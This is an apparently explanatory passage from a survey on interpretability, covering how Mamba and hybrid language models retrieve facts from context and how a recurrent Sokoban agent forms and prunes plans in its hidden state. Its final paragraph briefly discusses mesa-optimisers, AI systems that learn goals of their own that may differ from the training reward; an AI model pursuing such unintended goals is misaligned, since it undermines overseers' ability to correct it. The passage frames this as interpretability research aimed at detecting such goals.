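A single head matters so much only because the researchers had already removed the alternatives. The complete model retrieved one of 20 values from a list with 85.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 76% without the same gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. The next table shows MMLU scores for complete models as the researchers switched off more of the heads important for retrieval. Llamba-8B is a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama, and Zamba2-7B combines Mamba-2 layers with a few attention layers.

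| Heads switched off | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba-8B | Zamba2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1 | 60.7 | 65.1 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| 20 | 38.1 | 59.0 | 57.3 |
| 30 | 38.7 | 58.1 | 54.0 |

Knowledge scores fell by no more than about four points in any of the three models. Bick and colleagues conclude that recurrent models spread aggregation over many weak heads, each of which focuses less sharply on the right token. Their cut-down models support this, since Llama needed only one aggregate head to reach 98% of its MMLU score, while Llamba needed two to reach 95% and Falcon-Mamba-7B, a Mamba-1 model, needed four to reach 86%.

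The contrast is less clear in smaller models and on other measures. Removing ten heads lowered Llamba-3B's MMLU score by 9.9 points, compared with 7.2 points for the transformer Llama-3B, although removing more heads then did little further harm to Llamba-3B. In Llamba-8B, removing 30 heads raised perplexity on LAMBADA from 4.1 to 7.4, even though MMLU fell by less than three points. The researchers also chose the heads by how much damage removing each one alone caused, which can miss heads that substitute for one another.

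#### Putting attention back

A replacement experiment gives more direct evidence that recurrent layers fall short at aggregation. Bick and colleagues trained each Mamba-2 layer separately to reproduce the output of the corresponding Llama layer. The assembled model scored 64% on knowledge tasks, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%.

They then put back one original Llama layer at a time, without further training. Most replacements had little effect or lowered the score. Restoring layer 17, which contains two strong aggregate heads, raised the score to 50%. Restoring only those two heads also gave 50%, and restoring just one gave 44%. The two heads therefore accounted for much of the deficit, but half of the gap to Llama remained. Layers trained separately may also fail together in ways that layers trained as one model would not.

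Bick and colleagues contrasted their findings with direct retrieval in the toy networks, and suggested that shallow models trained on artificial tasks may develop mechanisms that don't carry over to language models. Later interventions on Mamba's convolutions narrow this difference, since the toy networks also associate first and retrieve afterwards. Arora and colleagues suggest that the mechanism they found on trees may explain the one in pretrained models.

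### A convolution in a pretrained Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) provide a closer parallel to the convolution result in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*. They studied a Mamba model with 370 million parameters on short texts about named people. In one text, three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, go to an office. The next sentence says that Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to someone, but stops before the name. The next word should be "Lucas", the only friend not already named in that sentence.

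Interchange interventions and layer removal both pointed to layer 39 of the model's 48. In that layer's state, traces of each name appeared one token after the name itself. Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution had moved the names. To find out which, the researchers separately replaced each of the convolution's four inputs with activations from a sentence containing other names. Replacing the input from the previous token had the largest effect, which indicates that the convolution moves each name one position forward before the layer stores it.

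The toy networks similarly move a key to a later token. But this task has no list of keys and values, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could not explain the shift. The shift is evidence that a pretrained Mamba uses its convolution to rearrange information before storing it, but not that it uses the same recall mechanism as the toy networks.

Their results also show why removing a layer can give a misleading picture of what it does. Setting the output of either the first layer or layer 39 to zero severely damaged the model. The researchers then blocked layers from moving the relevant names between tokens and searched for the smallest set of layers that still needed to do so. Layer 39 was in every set, but the first layer was in only 18%. The first layer seems mainly to prepare each token on its own.

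### What recurrent layers do beside attention

Many recent recurrent models are hybrids with some attention layers, and removal experiments suggest that these layers perform retrieval. Bick and colleagues stopped nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B from reading earlier tokens at the end of the prompt. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the score on knowledge tasks stayed at about 70%. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) report that removing attention from RecurrentGemma and Jamba reduced retrieval accuracy to 0%, and that 15% of the attention heads were enough for near-perfect retrieval. They conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention.

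*Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) found a corresponding division in the loss. Removing attention raised the loss more on questions that require retrieval, while removing recurrent layers raised it more in ordinary language modelling. Recurrent layers may still contribute to retrieval, because attention needs a query to search with and these layers could help produce it.

#### Removing a block and replacing its output

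In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) tested recall from context in Qwen3.5-9B, which has eight blocks, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one softmax attention layer. Each prompt contains eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and the model must give the value of one key. They cut the model off at different depths and found that retrieval first appears at the fifth attention layer.

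They then switched off the recurrent parts of the block just before that layer. The attention layer after the block gave the correct entry only 6% of its attention, down from 83%. Accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers retrieved the answer instead, so accuracy alone did not reveal the block's role.

An interchange intervention used two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the block's output at the last token of the first prompt into the model's run on the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question instead of the second's in 99% of cases. Copying the block's recurrent state instead of its output also changed the answer in 99% of cases. Copying the output of any other block had no effect.

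The removal test shows that the model can work without this block, because later recurrent layers carry a weaker signal about the requested key. When the block is present, however, it determines what the model retrieves, as the replacement test shows. Smaller models have less backup. In Granite-4.0-1B, which combines Mamba-2 with attention, removing the corresponding block reduced accuracy to zero.

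The block's function may be similar in separately trained models. Zeng and colleagues replaced Granite-4.0-1B's block with one from Qwen3.5-0.8B, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' activations, and accuracy recovered to 92%. When they switched off the recurrent parts of the inserted block, accuracy was only 28%, so the linear maps could not account for most of the recovery.

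Removing Qwen3.5-9B's first block had the opposite effect from removing the later one, reducing accuracy to about 1%. Replacing the first block with a linear function applied to each token separately restored accuracy to 100%. Retrieval evidently needed the block only to re-encode each token, which fits Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's finding about Mamba's first layer. Ordinary language modelling needed more, since perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 10.6 to 44.7 with the linear function in place.

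These results depend on replacing enough of the network at once. In the two Qwen models that Zeng and colleagues tested this way, replacing the output of any single layer in the decisive block did not change the answer. In Granite-4.0-7B, replacing one block changed the answer in at most 6% of cases, while replacing two together did so in 90% to 100%. Single-layer interventions were too fine to detect the effect. Arora and colleagues had the opposite problem, since their first interventions were too coarse to separate two steps inside a layer. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that the choice of prompts, the size of the replaced part and the measure of success can change the result.

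#### Recall after the last attention layer

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, used questions that require two steps. In one prompt, the ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the garden, and the question is where the ball is. The model must first find "Alice", which isn't in the question, and then use that name as the key to find "garden".

The researchers transferred the activation at the last token from one story to another, where each possible explanation predicts a different place. If the activation carries the finished answer, the model's prediction should shift towards the location from the first story, say the office. If it carries the key "Alice", the prediction should shift towards Alice's location in the new story. If it carries only the position of the relevant sentence, the prediction should shift towards the place mentioned at that position in the new story.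 A fourth place, which none of the explanations predicts, provides a baseline.

Just before the attention layer that contributed most to the answer, the activation carried mainly the key and some information about position. After that layer, the key had less effect and the finished answer had more. This happened in all twelve models, including ordinary transformers. In the hybrids tested further, recurrent layers supplied part of the key, and a few attention heads used it to look up the answer.

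To test whether recurrent layers can also retrieve on their own, Kale and colleagues replaced the recurrent states after a model's last attention layer with states from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. They left everything else unchanged. In four of seven hybrids, this raised the odds of Alice's new place relative to her original one. The increase was largest in Nemotron-H, at 2.7 times.

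The exchange rarely changed the model's first choice, because attention had already given the original answer a clear lead. When the researchers left out the last attention layer's update at the final token, the exchange raised by 22 percentage points the share of Nemotron-H's stories in which the newly stored place was the top answer. The recurrent layers can therefore retrieve a fact from their own state, though the model normally relies mainly on attention for this.

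This makes "exclusively" too strong for hybrids in general, but doesn't contradict Michalak and Abreu's results for their own models. RecurrentGemma-9B was one of the three hybrids in which the exchange had no such effect. Its state is a vector updated entry by entry, whereas Mamba-2 has a matrix of keys and values that it can search.

The design of the state does not determine whether a model shows the effect either. Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, which has Mamba-2 layers, showed no effect, but Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, which its developers made by pruning and retraining the 12B model, showed one. Even Nemotron-H showed no effect when the facts were room numbers instead of places. All these tests use generated lists of facts, so it is still unknown how often recurrent layers retrieve in this way from ordinary text.

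## A recurrent network that plans in Sokoban

Researchers usually judge a game-playing agent by a single score too, such as the share of puzzles it solves. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent agent on Sokoban puzzles with four boxes. They used model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. The agent received rewards for placing boxes and finishing a puzzle, and a small penalty for each step. They gave it no model of the rules and no search procedure.

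The agent's network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, is an LSTM whose state has the layout of the board. In the three-layer version, each square has 32 hidden values per layer. A channel is one of these values taken across all squares, so it forms a kind of map of the board. The gates update each square's values from its immediate neighbourhood, using the same weights (kernels) for every square. The network runs through its three layers three times before every move.

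### What the solve rate leaves open

After a billion training steps, this agent solved 99% of new puzzles. A deep convolutional network with no memory between moves (a ResNet) solved 96%, and an LSTM without the board-shaped state solved 74%. Three agents designed specifically for planning solved between 56% and 84%.

We can't tell from the 99% figure how the agent chooses its moves. It might work out a sequence of pushes in advance, or it might have learned thousands of reflexes, such as avoiding corners and pushing a box towards the nearest free target. Both methods could produce the same moves on most puzzles.

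The score also depends heavily on the choice of puzzles. For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained new versions of the recurrent agent and the ResNet. The recurrent agent solved 99.3% of the standard test puzzles, and the ResNet solved 97.9%. On medium-difficulty puzzles, which Guez and colleagues had selected because a weaker agent failed them ten times, the recurrent agent solved 76.6% and the ResNet 59.4%.

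Guez and colleagues proposed to recognise planning by an agent's behaviour. They expected a planning agent to generalise to new situations, learn from relatively little data and benefit from extra time to think. Their agent generalised well: it had trained with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% with seven. But an agent that reacts without planning can also generalise, so the effect of extra time is more informative.

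### Extra time and pacing

To give the agent more time, the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a puzzle. The board didn't change, so the network received no new information, but it solved about 5% more of the medium puzzles. A simpler LSTM did not improve. Taufeeque and colleagues found a gain of 4.7% with six extra steps and a slight decline beyond 16.

The gain was larger for puzzles with longer solutions. The agent solved some puzzles only when it had extra time. Without it, the agent placed its first box in these puzzles about four steps too early. In one of them, it moved one box aside, then pushed a second towards its target and cut off a third in the process. With six extra steps, it placed the second box first and left room for the others.

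The same board led to different moves after more computation, which rules out a fixed reaction to the current board. The network could still be using reflexes that need several rounds of computation to settle on a move.

The agent also sometimes walks in a loop early in a puzzle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 loops in medium puzzles, and most of the loops began in the first five steps. Making the agent pause for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with pauses for the same number of steps, the agent followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

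They concluded that training encourages this pacing because it gives the network time to compute. Some loops may have another cause. In a test level with two equally good routes, the agent took three steps to the right, then came back and went left, as if its plan had changed. But a retraining experiment supports the main explanation. The researchers added an action for standing still, with a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agents stood still instead of walking in loops, while the total number of steps spent on loops and pauses stayed roughly constant.

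### What the probes read

Taufeeque and colleagues then used linear probes, as in the studies of grammatical number, to look for a plan in the network's state. For each square, one probe predicts the direction in which a box will next leave it, if one does, and another does the same for the agent. Two more predict which box the agent will move next and which target it will fill next.

The box-direction probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. To find out whether the network uses what the probes read, the researchers changed the state $h$ just enough to raise a probe's score for a different direction to a chosen value $\alpha$. If $p$ is the probe's weight vector for that direction, the new state is

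$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p^\top h)$$

They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. The table shows how well each probe predicts and how often the change altered the agent's action as intended. The F1 score combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 100.

| Probe | Prediction (F1) | Average effect (%) | Best-case effect (%) |
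|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The best-case column counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without obviously trapping a box. Its success rates are higher partly because the intervention gets three chances. For the agent-direction probe, three independent attempts with a 7.1% success rate would succeed at least once about 20% of the time, which is almost exactly the reported figure.

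### Readable but not used

The agent-direction probe predicts fairly well, yet changing the state along the probe's direction rarely changes what the agent does. To see how this can happen, suppose two units always have the same value, 1 before a left move and −1 before a right move, and only the first unit controls the move. A probe with weights 1 and 3 would predict every move correctly.

Now suppose that both units are at −1, so the probe's score is −4, and we want to raise it to 4. The formula adds 0.8 to the first unit and 2.4 to the second, which gives −0.2 and 1.4. The probe now predicts a move to the left, but the first unit is still negative, so the agent goes right. Training pushes a probe to use any unit that correlates with the answer, whether or not the rest of the network uses that unit.

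Something similar seems to have happened in the Sokoban network. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the earlier probes gave weight both to channels that store the plan and to channels that merely correlate with it. Directly changing the agent-movement channels altered the action as intended in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe on the best-case measure. The difference was small for box movements (86.3% compared with 82.5%).

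The network therefore uses information about the agent's path, and the 7.1% mainly reflects how poorly this probe's direction matches what the network uses. Timing also matters because, according to Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent-movement channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the tests included both situations.

### A second agent

The timing may also explain an apparent contradiction with *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which Bush, Chung and colleagues used similar probes on their own agent, trained with the same architecture. Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on this study and both of Taufeeque's.

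Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board, to check that their original probes were not working out the agent's path themselves. The raw-board probes did much worse than those trained on the network's state. Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent took the short route by default. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for the direction that follows the long route at the start of that route.

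In levels with two routes for the agent, this intervention made the agent solve the level by the longer route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. In levels with two routes for a box, the intervention succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in at most 34% of cases on average.

Bush and colleagues found the agent's path easier to change than a box's, the reverse of what Taufeeque and colleagues had found. But in the agent levels, the agent first had to walk to the area with the boxes, so it was not yet pushing anything. Taufeeque and colleagues also changed only one square, while Bush and colleagues changed several and repeated most of the change at every step. Their 200 levels of each kind were rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary puzzles.

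Bush and colleagues also tracked the plan as it formed. In one level, the state first contained a short route that would have blocked a corridor with a box. Over the next few rounds of computation, a longer route that worked replaced it. Averaged over 1,000 puzzles, the plan became more accurate during 15 extra rounds. In snapshots from early training, agents whose states contained a clearer plan also tended to gain more from extra time. This fits the idea that extra time helps by improving the plan, though training could also improve both abilities separately.

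Taufeeque and colleagues also used probes to study pacing. In hard puzzles, the plan's F1 score rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and by 0.60 points per step at comparable times outside them. But the plan was worse when loops began, with an F1 score of 51 compared with 68, so it had more room to improve. A probe for whether the agent was in a loop did poorly. The researchers call most loops deliberate, but this need not mean that the network keeps track of them.

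### How the plan grows

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues went beyond probes and examined the weights of the agent from the 2024 study. They labelled its 96 channels by hand and found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, store parts of a path. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed to the right.

The kernels between these channels build the plan. Leaving out the gates and all other channels, we can write the update of a "box right" channel $r$ along one row of the board as

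$$r_{n+1}(x) = g\big(a\,r_n(x) + b\,r_n(x-1) + c\,r_n(x+1) + s(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the column, $n$ counts rounds of computation, and $s(x)$ is the contribution from the boxes, targets and walls. The weight $a$ maintains the existing plan, $b$ extends it forwards from a box, and $c$ extends it backwards from a target.

Suppose a box is in column 2 and its target is in column 6. The box needs pushes to the right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. The input first activates column 2 and column 5, which is next to the target. In the next round, the first activation spreads to column 3 and the second to column 4, so the two halves of the path meet. Negative input at the target stops the path from continuing past it.

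Other kernels let a path turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the kernels for straight lines, so paths turn mostly when they can't continue straight. If two directions are active at one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Separate long-term channels hold pushes more than about ten steps away, which lets the network store a second push from the same square until the first is over.

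The same kernels also remove bad branches. When a path runs into a wall, the wall contributes a negative value, and the kernels spread it back along the path as they do positive values. In one large level, a path growing backwards from the target reached a junction, continued straight and hit a dead end. The negative values weakened that branch until the alternative at the junction replaced it and led to a solution.

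The network plans the agent's own moves last. Other channels copy the planned pushes, shifted by one square to where the agent has to stand, and add a path to that square. A final set of channels picks out the next move.

### Testing the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next by erasing the channels' previous values at every step and letting the network recompute them from the current board. This avoids some of the problems of fixing a unit at zero, because the channels still receive normal input. The solve rate on medium puzzles fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

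They tested how the network removes bad branches by making the negative values at the wall positive. In the large level, the network then planned a path through the wall. They repeated this in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to disappear next to a negative value. The change preserved the plan in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as choosing between directions.

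Another test changed the network's weights. The original network failed on some boards much larger than those it had trained on, because the path faded as it got longer. Multiplying the state-update kernels by 1.2 kept the path active for longer, and the agent solved a 40 × 40 level. The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix reports that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop and other activity became chaotic.

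The network evidently carries most of its plan in the hidden state, which is not where standard LSTM theory would predict. Fixing the hidden state at its average at the start of each step left the agent unable to solve any level. Doing the same to the memory cells lowered performance by 21%, and doing it to the forget gates lowered it by only 2.7%.

Four more networks, trained from different random starts, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most also had the same competition between directions. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network, though all five have the same architecture and were trained on the same game.

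### Whether this is planning

Whether the network plans depends partly on the definition of planning. Bush and colleagues require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The interventions support well the claims that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates plans comes mainly from individual examples and the tests with walls. This evidence shows that the network rejects impossible routes, which is a limited kind of evaluation.

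In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best. They found no sign of such value estimates and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search. The 2025 study found competing paths and a process that selects the stronger one. The study likens a path's activation to an estimate of value.

But the activation does not measure how good a path is. The network normally favours short routes because they take fewer rounds to complete. When Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two unfinished routes in its state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one. The network therefore seems to plan, in that it builds a route before acting and discards routes that fail, but this doesn't mean that it compares the rewards of different routes.

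Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square can change its plan. They also could not interpret 21 of the channels. The agent also fails in some simple cases. In one level, it kept trying to put two boxes on the same target.

Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless present this agent as proof that mesa-optimisers exist. These are AI systems that learn to pursue goals of their own through internal reasoning, and some researchers worry that those goals could differ from what training rewarded. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the difference between this agent's learned preference and the training reward as harmless. Their argument depends on treating path activation as a value the network optimises, which is the least certain part of their account. They also hope that identifying a model's goals directly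 will help researchers detect and correct unintended ones.
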